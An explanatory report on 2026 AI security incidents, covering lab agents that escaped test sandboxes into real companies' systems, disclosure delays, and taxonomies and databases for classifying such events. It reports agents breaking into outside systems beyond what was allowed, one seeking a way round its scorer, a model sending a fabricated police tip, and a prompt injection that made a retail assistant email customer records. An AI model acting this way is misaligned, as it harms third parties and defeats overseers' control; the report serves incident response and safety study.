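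Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents at the four laboratories shared one cause, a badly configured test environment, and are therefore better understood as a problem of managing a supplier than as evidence of what models can do. Anthropic likewise considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising one. Anthropic itself also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. A record that listed only the misconfiguration would omit the models' behaviour.

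### Whether an earlier warning would have prevented anything

Slow disclosure did not cause Google's break-ins. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration before the July review, and Irregular also credits Anthropic with the discovery, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Google's incidents were about two months old by then, so nobody knew of the fault in time to share a warning in May.

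If Anthropic or Irregular had spotted the open connection in April, Irregular could have closed it before Google's tests and prevented the later failures. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time, or checking all routes to the internet beforehand, would have helped. A message to Irregular would have been enough to get the connection closed, without a public repository. Irregular told OpenAI two days after it heard from Anthropic, and Lahav says the repair was simple and took less than a day.

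A stronger argument for sharing is that OpenAI could have warned other laboratories in late May, when its staff saw agents gain forbidden internet access. Anthropic might then have searched for its own incidents two months earlier, and it needed only a day to find them once it started looking. An earlier search would have been too late for the victims in April, but it might have helped any later ones. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents between April and July, although July may be when Anthropic found them.

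AISI's test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement and one day after Anthropic had identified its three incidents. Anthropic later concluded that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt named systems that were in and out of scope but did not explain how agents could use their internet access, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. Anthropic's lesson was therefore relevant, but it had not yet been published, and one day was very little time to work it out and share it.

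The victims had more to gain from an early warning than the other laboratories did. The models had mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and other basic flaws that any criminal could have used. The companies had no particular reason to fix these flaws until someone told them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach on 27 July had not detected the intrusions. If either deletes its logs after 90 days, it would by then have lost those from before 28 April.

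### The Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's agents broke into a portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later, according to TechRadar. If logs were kept for 90 days, Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, would have had less than a week to save the first records before they were deleted.

Those 84 days between the break-in and the notice include both the time OpenAI took to discover what its agent had done and the time it then took to report it. A laboratory that learns of a break-in in September and reports it the next day has poor monitoring, but one that knew in June withheld information the victim needed.

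Quick discovery could also have given OpenAI another warning before its agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. But OpenAI had already received several warnings and continued its tests, so another might have changed nothing.

### Manifold Security's ledger

Manifold Security, an AI security company, has tried to measure how typical such delays are. Its ledger, described in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, held 59 incidents on 30 October 2026. Manifold includes publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The incidents happened between July 2025 and September 2026 and range from sandbox escapes to software supply chain compromises.

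Manifold found that the median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure of the incident was 70 days. It judged that companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents, or about 14 of the 59, and the exact model and version in 12%, or about seven. Companies had not fully disclosed 92% of all the "core details" of an agent's setup, which also include its standing instructions and reasoning settings.

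These figures come from Manifold, a vendor that benefits commercially from concern about agents. They also depend heavily on what counts as full disclosure. Anthropic named two of its models and described the third only as an internal research test model. A strict reviewer would mark the third as missing, while a lenient one might give partial credit. IT Brew does not report how Manifold treated such cases or whether a second person checked its judgements.

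The median also omits incidents that companies are still keeping quiet about, because the ledger lists an incident only after someone has made it public. The typical delay across all incidents is therefore probably longer than 70 days.

Measuring the delay from the agent's first action also hides large differences between companies. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months, but Anthropic published them six days after finding them. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and confirmed them about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Better monitoring could help a laboratory notice incidents sooner, but Google chose to wait those seven weeks after it already knew.

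Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". He accepted that the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long a company needs to fix its weaknesses.

### What responders lose without an earlier case

If the security company whose scanner ran the malicious package had noticed someone using its stolen credentials, it would probably have suspected a criminal who planted the package to steal passwords. It might have waited for a ransom demand or searched for a buyer of its data. It would have had little reason to suspect a laboratory's test, because no laboratory had yet disclosed one that had gone wrong in this way. Anthropic was in a much better position in July because, after OpenAI's announcement, it knew to look for models reaching the internet from test environments that should have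 been sealed.

That hypothesis also made it possible to judge the scope. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found that six involved a break-in. Few organisations would examine that many records without knowing roughly what to look for. The owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package faced a harder problem, because the package was no longer on PyPI after an hour. Anthropic did not give PyPI technical details that could help identify it until July.

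Basing a search on an earlier case can also make it too narrow. TechRadar reports that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that this went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic began its review five days after the tip, but it was looking for break-ins during cybersecurity tests, and a false report to the police may not have resembled anything it was searching for.

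Responders can choose the wrong containment measure if they know only the outline of the most similar past incident. Closing the open connection was enough at Irregular, but it would have failed at OpenAI, where agents found unknown flaws and made their own way out. AISI needed the connection for its test to be realistic, so it had to rely on monitoring. This raised an alarm about unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. For the security company, removing the package would have left Mythos 5 with the credentials it already held. A list might describe all of these events as "model reached the internet during a test", but a responder could learn almost nothing from that description about what to switch off.

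It is hard to judge how severe an incident is without comparing it to others. Google told the Guardian, whose report The Irish Times carried, that its incidents did not require public disclosure because the models had not damaged the companies. But the same fault had let models into systems at several other organisations, including a live database. That makes it a serious failure by a supplier that at least four leading laboratories relied on, even though Google's incidents, which involved a guessed password and two sets of leaked credentials, seem minor on their own. The other three laboratories had already published their incidents when Google confirmed its own, so Google could have compared them, but it still judged its case separately.

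The laboratories also differed in whom they notified. Anthropic told Irregular, PyPI and the organisations it could reach, and then the public. Google says it notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew. AISI contained its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it until 3 August. Earlier cases would have suggested notifying more parties, starting with the testing company's other clients, who may have the same fault. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that the safety of AI customers should come first, which in his view may mean contacting the people who use the software before going public.

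In a commentary for SC Media, the founders of the company AIUC argue that when companies keep incidents to themselves, each has to discover the same problems separately. The events of summer 2026 only partly support this, because the Irregular fault spread before anyone had discovered it. But after OpenAI's disclosure, a competitor checked its own records within two days, the shared supplier learned of its mistake within a week, and three more laboratories heard about break-ins they had missed.

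### Why laboratories disclose late or only in part

Companies may fear legal liability, as AIUC's founders acknowledge. Breaking into a stranger's server may be a crime when a person does it, and nobody has settled who is legally responsible when a model does. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action and whether the police had been in touch about possible computer misuse offences, but none of them answered. A detailed post-mortem could become evidence in such a case, so lawyers have a reason to recommend a short statement.

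Unpatched flaws are a better reason to withhold technical detail. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported the previously unknown flaw to the software's maker and worked with it on a patch. Publishing the method before the patch was ready would have helped criminals use it. Victims' weaknesses need the same care, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had entered. Google could still have announced in August that Gemini had broken into three companies, without naming them or exposing either kind of flaw, especially as Irregular had already repaired the test environment.

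The most common explanation for the delay is an unfinished investigation. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had "all the facts". On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, because its own investigation was still going on. About a week later its co-founder Omer Nevo told Calcalist that the company had investigated what happened and "what all the effects were", but Google's incidents did not become public for another month. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company timed the post so that it and some of the other parties could complete their disclosure processes. That is considerate towards clients, and a testing company that exposed them without permission would soon lose them. But it also meant that Irregular, which had the best view of what happened across all four laboratories, was the least free to describe it.

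Google had a different reason. It thought there was little to report, and ETV Bharat adds that Google believed its safety checks had worked as intended. This is not very convincing, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems, and the barrier meant to keep it off the internet had failed completely.

Disclosure also brings political pressure. The Irish Times reports that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic led Senator Bernie Sanders to demand that the companies pause development. Because Google delayed its disclosure, it avoided some of that attention in August, and other laboratories have probably noticed. Where the law does not require a report, a company that publishes early may look worse than one that had the same incident and kept quiet.

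Anthropic's post is a fair example of what a laboratory can do despite these pressures. Anthropic published it six days after the discovery, while still trying to reach one of the victims and before any outside review. It named the testing company, described each incident separately and admitted that its explanation might change. On 3 August it corrected one detail, the name of the test in the Hugging Face incident, and dated the correction.

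## Classifying AI security incidents

A published incident report helps other responders only if they can find it, which depends largely on how it was classified. An incident taxonomy is a fixed set of categories and fields for describing incidents so that people can compare, search and count them. Several taxonomies cover AI, but they classify different things, including weaknesses, attacks, harms and causes. Two careful people can therefore file the same event in places where neither would look for the other's record.

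### What a category does during a response

At the furniture retailer discussed earlier, the support assistant read a hidden instruction on a forum page and emailed 300 customers' records to an attacker. The category assigned to the case in the first hour largely determines which team receives it. If the service desk logs the customers' complaints as fraud, they go to customer support. If analysts log an account takeover, the identity team starts looking for a stolen password. Logging the case as prompt injection would send it straight to the people who can withdraw the assistant's permission to send email.

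At a CVE Program forum (2026) on finding vulnerabilities with AI, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that identifying the right product or engineering team for a report can be difficult at higher volumes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The person who first reports an incident may have no technical vocabulary, so whoever sorts the reports has to recognise a possible prompt injection in a complaint like "the caller knew what I had ordered".

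Categories also help a team set severity, although the type of attack alone is rarely enough. A prompt injection that exports customer records needs an immediate response, unlike one that only produces a rude reply. Sidhu and colleagues found no standardised classification system for AI incidents, and say this may make triage hard to compare between providers, sectors and countries.

Legal duties can depend on the category too. The EU AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. A team that misclassifies the harm could miss its deadline. The category may also determine whether a responder at another shop finds the retailer's case months later.

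When no category fits an incident, people tend to choose the nearest one or "other". In July 2026 OpenAI's responders treated the agents' takeover of an internal service as an ordinary server compromise. On-call staff had already found the message board, but the leaders of the response had not heard about it. A better category would have given the on-call staff a reason to pass the report on, though it might not have persuaded anyone to stop the test.

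Incident categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology that preceded transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Its maintainers could add new categories, but then they could no longer compare this year's figures with earlier ones.

### How CVE and CWE work

Security teams already share a system for naming vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describe the program as a voluntary, international effort to identify, define and catalogue vulnerabilities. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers and publish a record for each. Under its published policy, OpenAI does this for flaws that outsiders report in its own products and that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability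 (OpenAI, 2025). Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also received temporary authority to number flaws that their models discover in certain other software.

The system works well for flaws in software with numbered versions. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the record CVE-2024-3303 for GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record lists the affected version ranges, the first being 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so an administrator can check the installed version and update it.

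The GitLab record also carries a class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the list, and its *News & Events* (2026) reports 956 weaknesses in the version of 28 October 2026. A CVE identifier refers to one flaw in one product, and the CWE class gives the type of mistake behind it. GitLab's class, described in MITRE's *CWE-1427*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's instructions.

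Neither system describes an incident. A CVE record need not mention a victim, and Ray Carney of Tenable told the July forum that such a record does not show an organisation what to fix first. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys wanted records to show more clearly how weaknesses combine. The retailer's leak required four things at once: text that customers could not see, an assistant that could browse the web, access to every order and permission to email anyone. A responder would not learn from four separate records that the four had combined to cause a leak.

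### Why they fit model failures poorly

AI security incidents are hard to classify partly because of the secrecy around models' weights and settings, which can determine whether an attack works. A retailer could name the model it rents without knowing what about that model made an attack succeed.

Known weaknesses in models also tend to have no patch. MITRE recommends running the same test several times and testing again whenever the weights change. A team that has mitigated a prompt injection therefore cannot promise, as GitLab could, that everyone on a certain version is safe.

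The damage depends on what the model is connected to, and MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual". The same weakness might make one chatbot print a racial slur and let an attacker run programs through another. The severity of the retailer's case came from the model's connection to the order database and the mail account.

The classes are still rough. In April 2026 the list had only four weaknesses specific to AI, and MITRE's *CWE CATEGORY* page notes that it was still difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. For example, MITRE advises that indirect prompt injection, the attack on the retailer, may need a different class from CWE-1427 if the real mistake was to trust the outside source. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows a record for a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a programming tool, that let a malicious code repository replace the instructions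 of its AI assistant. The record lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, the class for including functions from an untrusted source. A responder who searches for only one class will miss similar cases coded only under the other.

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that most of these problems disappear if people stop giving CVE identifiers to models. It proposes two tests for whether a model should get one. The model must have failed at its intended task in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks almost no case meets these tests, because a model that responds to a hostile prompt is processing its input as designed. It places the fault with the application that exposed the model. NVIDIA compares this to a website that passes a visitor's text unchecked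 to its database, a flaw that programmers fix in the website rather than the database. The one possible exception it gives is a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the altered weights are a specific object that people can track.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* give some support to this view. The programme's AI working group, which was drafting guidance on when to assign identifiers, emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models. The retailer's best fix was also in the application, where it could restrict whom the assistant emailed.

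But NVIDIA releases its own models, so it has an interest in keeping vulnerability records off them, and its argument leaves out differences between models. In Wang and colleagues' replications, some models repeated the reported mistake more often than others, which a company choosing a model for its mail assistant would want to know. An error rate describes a tendency, so it doesn't fit well in a CVE record, but moving the CVE to the application leaves the error rate with no record at all.

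Control incidents fit even less well. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which OpenAI reported to the software's maker. An ordinary CVE identifier could cover the flaw but not the agents' decision to exploit it. Analysts who later studied the July break-in only through CVE records would find software bugs but no record of the agents' involvement.

Counts of AI vulnerabilities have the same uncertainty about scope. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found only four AI-related CVEs for 2024, all involving prompt injection, and 13 for 2025 by the time it was written. It treated ordinary software with AI features as an edge case. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used separate categories for attacks on AI and for flaws in the AI supply chain, so its analysis includes much of that ordinary software. The choice matters because,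 as MITRE notes, many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities come from mistakes that occur in most kinds of software.

### A taxonomy for attacks on AI

Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI security incidents need their own reporting scheme. In their view, CVE is too general and does not account for companies that withhold their models and data. General collections of AI incidents cover anything from unethical uses to deepfakes, draw mostly on news and research papers, and seldom include the details a security team needs, such as what access the attacker had and which defences failed.

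They first asked twelve experts in AI red teaming, security, governance and market oversight what a report should contain. They compared the answers with existing databases and model cards (the summaries that developers publish about their models), then removed duplicates. The result has 30 fields. The table groups them and shows what the retailer could enter.

| Part | Fields | The retailer's entry |
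|---|---|---|
| Meta information | Incident ID; reporter; organisation; date | An ID and a date; it may withhold both names |
| Model | Type; version; detailed specification, such as the weights | A generative model and its version, without the weights |
| Stage and use | Life-cycle stage; physical setting or not; intended use; actual use if different | In operation; not physical; answering customers; exporting their records |
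| Supply chain | Origin of the data, the weights and the code | Its own code; the rest only if the developer discloses it |
| Instructions | System prompt | The assistant's standing instructions |
| Event | Real attack or test finding; root cause; malicious intent; attack type | Real attack; the assistant could open any order and email anyone; yes; indirect prompt injection |
| Components | Target asset; hardware; who had access to the model and its data | The whole system; no role; customers could only send messages |
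| Defences | Security measures; fail-safe measures | Any filters in place; nothing that stopped the email |
| Implications | Rules broken; harm; effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability; risk to other systems | Possibly data protection law; 300 customers exposed; confidentiality; yes, for assistants with similar permissions |
| Appendix | Links to related incidents; comments | Similar injections; a copy of the hidden text |

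This record is much better than a CVE entry because another retailer could read the root cause and check its own assistant's permissions the same day. But a firm that rents its model cannot complete several of the fields, and the developer that could may regard the answers as trade secrets. Bieringer and colleagues suggest giving the exact model version without the weights, or passing sensitive details through a trusted third party.

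Three people who had helped design the classification scheme tried it on incidents from existing databases. They mostly agreed, but differed on fields such as the type of harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. They also differed on whether other systems were at risk, which they knew of no standard method to assess. Responders depend on these judgements to set severity and decide whom to warn. Reporters who had no part in designing the scheme would probably disagree more often.

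Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Some people may think AI attacks are still too rare to need a scheme, though that was easier to believe before the incidents of 2026. CVE might be enough if regulators forced companies to disclose more about their models. Someone could also extend an existing AI incident database to cover security. Reporters may find the form too long, and the designers are open to a shorter version.

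A more serious limitation for current incidents is that the scheme does not handle agents, multi-model systems, or the use of AI to attack others. For example, the access field records who could reach the model and its data, but after an agent incident responders mainly need to know what the model could reach. The retailer has to record the assistant's mail permission under "root cause", which someone can fill in only after understanding the incident.

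The definition is also awkward because it requires an actual or potential effect on an AI system's security that leads to harm, yet it is meant to include findings from tests, which usually harm nobody. Its source acknowledges that it may later make sense to count only incidents with identified harm. That would exclude near misses, such as a leak that a mail filter blocks.

### Taxonomies of harm, cause and risk

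Other schemes classify incidents by harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm. It also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) lists the four elements that CSET requires before an event counts as AI harm: someone who suffered, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

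Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) covers technical causes. An annotator records what the system was for, such as recognising faces, what technology it used, and why it failed, for example because it had too little training data. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential" and can attach the passage that supports it. Krawczyk and colleagues say GMF was designed for short, incomplete or noisy reports, which makes it practical for incidents known only from the press.

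The MIT AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. OWASP, the security non-profit, ranks risks for application developers. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten classes for 2026, headed by prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power or independence than its task requires. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agents, which appears in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025).

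| Scheme | What it classifies | Who uses it | Extent of use on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm | Annotators of the AI Incident Database | Part of the database |
| GMF | Purpose, technology and technical cause | Annotators of the AI Incident Database | Part of the database |
| MIT causal and domain | Cause and type of risk | MIT's AI Incident Tracker, through a language model | The tracker's copy of the database |
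| OWASP lists | Risks in applications and agents | Developers and security teams | Mainly a guide to prevention |

The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in the basic facts for nearly every entry but complete the optional taxonomy fields inconsistently. MIT's tracker covers more incidents because a language model assigns its labels, but this makes the labels somewhat less reliable. A search of the database by type of harm or failure may therefore miss relevant incidents that are unlabelled.

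### Two incidents under six schemes

The next table codes the retailer's leak and, as an example of a control incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The codings are illustrative and do not come from the schemes' maintainers.

| Scheme | Retailer's leak | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's two working categories | AI under attack | Misuse or malfunction |
| CWE | CWE-1427, CWE-829 or both | Ordinary software weaknesses; no class for the agents' behaviour |
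| Bieringer and colleagues | Attack on an AI system with malicious intent; loss of confidentiality | Outside the scheme: no malicious attacker, and agents attacked another company |
| CSET | Loss of privacy has occurred; financial loss may follow | Harm to Hugging Face through theft of data and the cost of repairs |
| GMF | Customer support; language model; obeyed text from a web page (known) | Hacking test; language-model agents; sought a way round the scorer (potential) |
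| MIT causal | Human and intentional, or AI and unintentional; after deployment | AI; intentional or not, depending on whose intention counts; before deployment |
| OWASP list for language-model applications | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency | No close match; the list for agents is a more natural place |

The table compares six published taxonomies with NIST's two categories. The taxonomies disagree most about whether an incident requires an attacker. Bieringer and colleagues include a field for malicious intent to check that an event is an AI security incident, so a database built on their scheme would contain the leak and exclude the break-in. A researcher who used it to study how often AI systems cause security incidents would badly undercount them, because most of the harmful agent incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue had no attacker.

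MIT's causal scheme covers both events, but the term "intentional" is ambiguous in each case. In the leak, a person planned the theft, and the assistant carried it out with no such plan of its own. In the break-in, the agents deliberately sought access to Hugging Face, but OpenAI never wanted them to. An analyst could therefore reasonably count zero, one or two intentional incidents.

Searches go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a bank's mail assistant sends account details to a stranger, and nobody yet knows why. Searching by harm under CSET, or for disclosure of sensitive information under OWASP, would probably lead the bank to the retailer's case. The bank can search for CWE-1427 only if it already knows the cause. Harm and observed behaviour are therefore better search terms in the first hours, and causes become useful once the investigation has found some.

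None of the schemes has a dedicated field for what the AI system could reach, although this is the most useful feature the two incidents share with other agent failures. The retailer needed to know that its assistant could email anyone, and OpenAI needed to know that an internal service provided a route to the internet. OWASP's "excessive agency" nearly covers the leak, but it fits the OpenAI incident less well because the agents took access that nobody had given them.

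Even people who agree on the categories must decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, especially when the same failure recurs. One misconfiguration at the testing company Irregular led to break-ins that four laboratories reported separately, with as many as eight victims in total. A database could count these as one incident, four or as many as eight. The AI Incident Database offers a partial solution by recording similar events involving the same systems as variants of one incident. Readers can't meaningfully compare totals from different databases without knowing how each one counts incidents.

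### When misuse becomes a security matter

McGregor (2026), who directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains the AI Incident Database, divides incidents into accidents, misuse and security incidents. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, he proposes a useful rule for cases that fall between misuse and security: misuse becomes a security incident when a guardrail is supposed to stop it. Under this rule, getting a hosted model to serve a request that its provider does not intend it to serve is a security incident.

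At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon classified a criminal asking a hosted model for help with a bioweapon as misuse or malfunction. Under McGregor's rule, it would be a security incident if the criminal got past the provider's filter against such requests. If the model had no such filter, the result might be just as dangerous, but it would still be misuse.

The rule makes sense for a response team, because someone has defeated a control that someone else has to repair. It could also make companies more willing to share what happened. McGregor observes that companies already collaborate on security, but that records of accidents and malfunctions are politically difficult because they may be evidence in a product liability case.

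The rule is less suitable for measuring trends. If a provider adds ten guardrails, its count of security incidents can rise even if its users behave as before, because there are more guardrails to bypass. The rule also doesn't account for the user's purpose. If Hugging Face's investigators had bypassed the safety filters that blocked their log analysis, the rule would have classified this as a security incident, even though they were responding to an incident at the time. A separate field for purpose would distinguish such cases.

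McGregor applied the rule to misuse by people, but the same reasoning applies to control incidents. A sandbox is also a barrier built to prevent certain behaviour. When an agent breaks out of one, a control has failed, and the security team has to respond whether or not anyone attacked the agent.

### One common scheme or several

The case for a single scheme is mostly practical. Responders would have to learn only one vocabulary, researchers could combine figures from different countries, and a laboratory could search every database at once. CVE shows how valuable this can be, because it lets organisations that agree about little else use the same identifier for the same flaw.

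CVE succeeds partly because people using an identifier need to agree only that two reports concern the same flaw. A common taxonomy would also require them to agree on causes, harms and intentions, and even the designers of one scheme disagreed about these in a small trial.

Sidhu and colleagues sensibly distinguish definitions from taxonomies. Regulators eventually have to reconcile their definitions, because these determine who must report what. Several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions, and one database can use them all. For example, a hospital choosing an AI system may want to search by harm, while an engineer repairing one wants to search by technical cause.

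Changing a common scheme is also disruptive. In October 2026 MITRE released CWE 5.0 with a new data structure that could break the software of organisations relying on the old one, so MITRE also published an edition in the old format. The new structure adds life-cycle phases for AI and a relation called "Overlaps" for weaknesses that partly cover the same ground. CWE still has to allow for overlaps after 20 years of maintenance, so a newer scheme for AI incidents is unlikely to produce perfectly separate categories.

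McGregor favours many databases, run by different organisations for different purposes, that share their data. He lists common data fields among the tasks for NIST and asks people to be specific about the type of incident they mean. This seems the better approach, provided the shared fields record facts more than interpretations. For nearly every entry in the AI Incident Database, contributors supply a title, a description, an approximate date, the system, the organisation that deployed it and those it harmed, but they often leave the interpretive labels blank.

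For security incidents, the shared fields would also need to cover the model version, what the system could access, links to related incidents, and whether an attacker was involved. The attacker field should allow "not yet known", since neither the retailer nor Hugging Face could have answered it on the first day. GMF already has separate labels for known and potential causes. If every record had these shared fields, one organisation could add CSET's harms and another MIT's causes, and a responder could still find the record without knowing which scheme its author used.

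## Public databases and catalogues of AI incidents

A responder looking for an earlier case can search several public collections. The AI Incident Database (AIID) holds thousands of reports on events ranging from fatal car crashes to deepfakes. Other collections cover news from around the world, failures of AI agents, attackers' techniques, or weaknesses in models. Little of this material concerns security, and much of it gives no technical cause.

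### How a record enters the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. McGregor explains that it uses the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" exclude intended harms, while "vulnerability" and "threat" do not describe events. The database therefore includes both attacks and honest mistakes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, gives the database's working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system.

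Suppose a newspaper reports that the furniture retailer's assistant sent 300 customers' details to a stranger. Anyone can submit the article for review, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. This one does, because an AI system played a part in harming customers. If a mail filter had stopped the email, the editors would still accept the event as a near harm, as they did when Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. If a researcher had only warned that the assistant might obey hidden text, the editors would file the warning as an "issue", meaning a harm that has yet to occur or come to light. They plan to align this category with what the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls a hazard.

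The editors also check whether the database already covers the event. Five articles about the retailer's leak would become five reports under one incident number. If the same attack worked on the same assistant at another shop, the editors could list that case as a variant, meaning one with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. A different company's assistant with the same excessive permissions would not strictly qualify, although its owner could learn just as much from the retailer's leak.

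*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently judge every factual claim. Its editors do not investigate what happened. The database's website has a separate page for reports that may have problems. But if the newspaper had blamed the retailer's leak on a stolen password and never mentioned the assistant, the database would have no record of the leak to correct.

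Editors match new reports to existing incidents by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes software that could help them. It converts the text of each report and each known incident into embeddings, then ranks the incidents by similarity to the report. In a test on 475 reports, the correct incident was among the software's top three suggestions 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard keyword method. The software's figure fell to 77% when it used only titles.

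These results are promising, but every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test did not show whether the software would help editors recognise a new event. A false match could hide an incident that has no precedent. Russo and colleagues had not yet tried the software in the editors' daily work.

In March 2026 the database contained 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident. Krawczyk and colleagues took this count from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which gives the number of reports it has processed. McGregor gave a figure of 6,173 reports in May. By the end of July the incident numbers had reached 1618, according to Atherton (2026), who edits the database.

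### What the editors have learned

Paeth and colleagues drew lessons from seven years of this work, and most of these lessons apply to security incidents. One is that many incidents have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, or when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. Security teams face the same difficulty with incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, which lasted 44 hours or three months, depending on which events one counts.

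Repeated failures are also hard to tell apart. Two crashes of the same car model may have different causes, such as unexpected braking and a misread stop sign, but reports often lack the details needed to distinguish them. Language models make this harder because even a rare error in a product with millions of users can affect thousands of people. Paeth and colleagues recommend that any reporting system have a method for grouping similar events, especially if it must record every instance of harm.

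Editors also often lack basic facts, such as a model's exact configuration, which outsiders usually cannot learn. Other facts are lost to everyone, perhaps because the system kept too few logs or someone destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report. They want reporting systems to use methods that allow for uncertainty, and note that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

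Even when the facts are available, people interpret them differently. CSET repeatedly refined the definitions, examples and procedures for its harm taxonomy. This reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it, partly because they had different cultural and personal backgrounds.

### The other collections

The collections differ in what they accept. If a mail filter had blocked the retailer's leak, AIID could still list it as a near harm. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so the event would probably be a hazard instead. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository accepts potential harm, but Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". An attack that the retailer kept secret would not be an incident under that definition.

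The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) identifies incidents from news coverage. The OECD said that the first version scanned 150,000 news sources worldwide in real time, and a later OECD presentation describes daily monitoring of mainstream media. The system groups articles about the same event and labels the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the place. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns of possible errors and omissions. AIM is a quick way to check whether the press has covered a similar event, but its labels contain little information about how a failure happened.

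AIAAIC's curators compile entries by hand and accept suggestions from the public. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared AIAAIC's fields with those of AIID. At the time, AIAAIC had more than 850 entries and recorded the year, country, sector, operator and purpose of a system, along with the issues it raised. These fields could help the retailer find other incidents in retail, but not incidents involving other assistants with permission to send email.

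The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents from the AIID, rather than collecting its own, by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and risk level under the EU AI Act. In one version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository found that only 2% of incidents happened before deployment. The break-ins at Hugging Face and during Irregular's tests belong in that group, so the tracker's overall figures are a poor guide to what goes wrong in laboratories' own tests.

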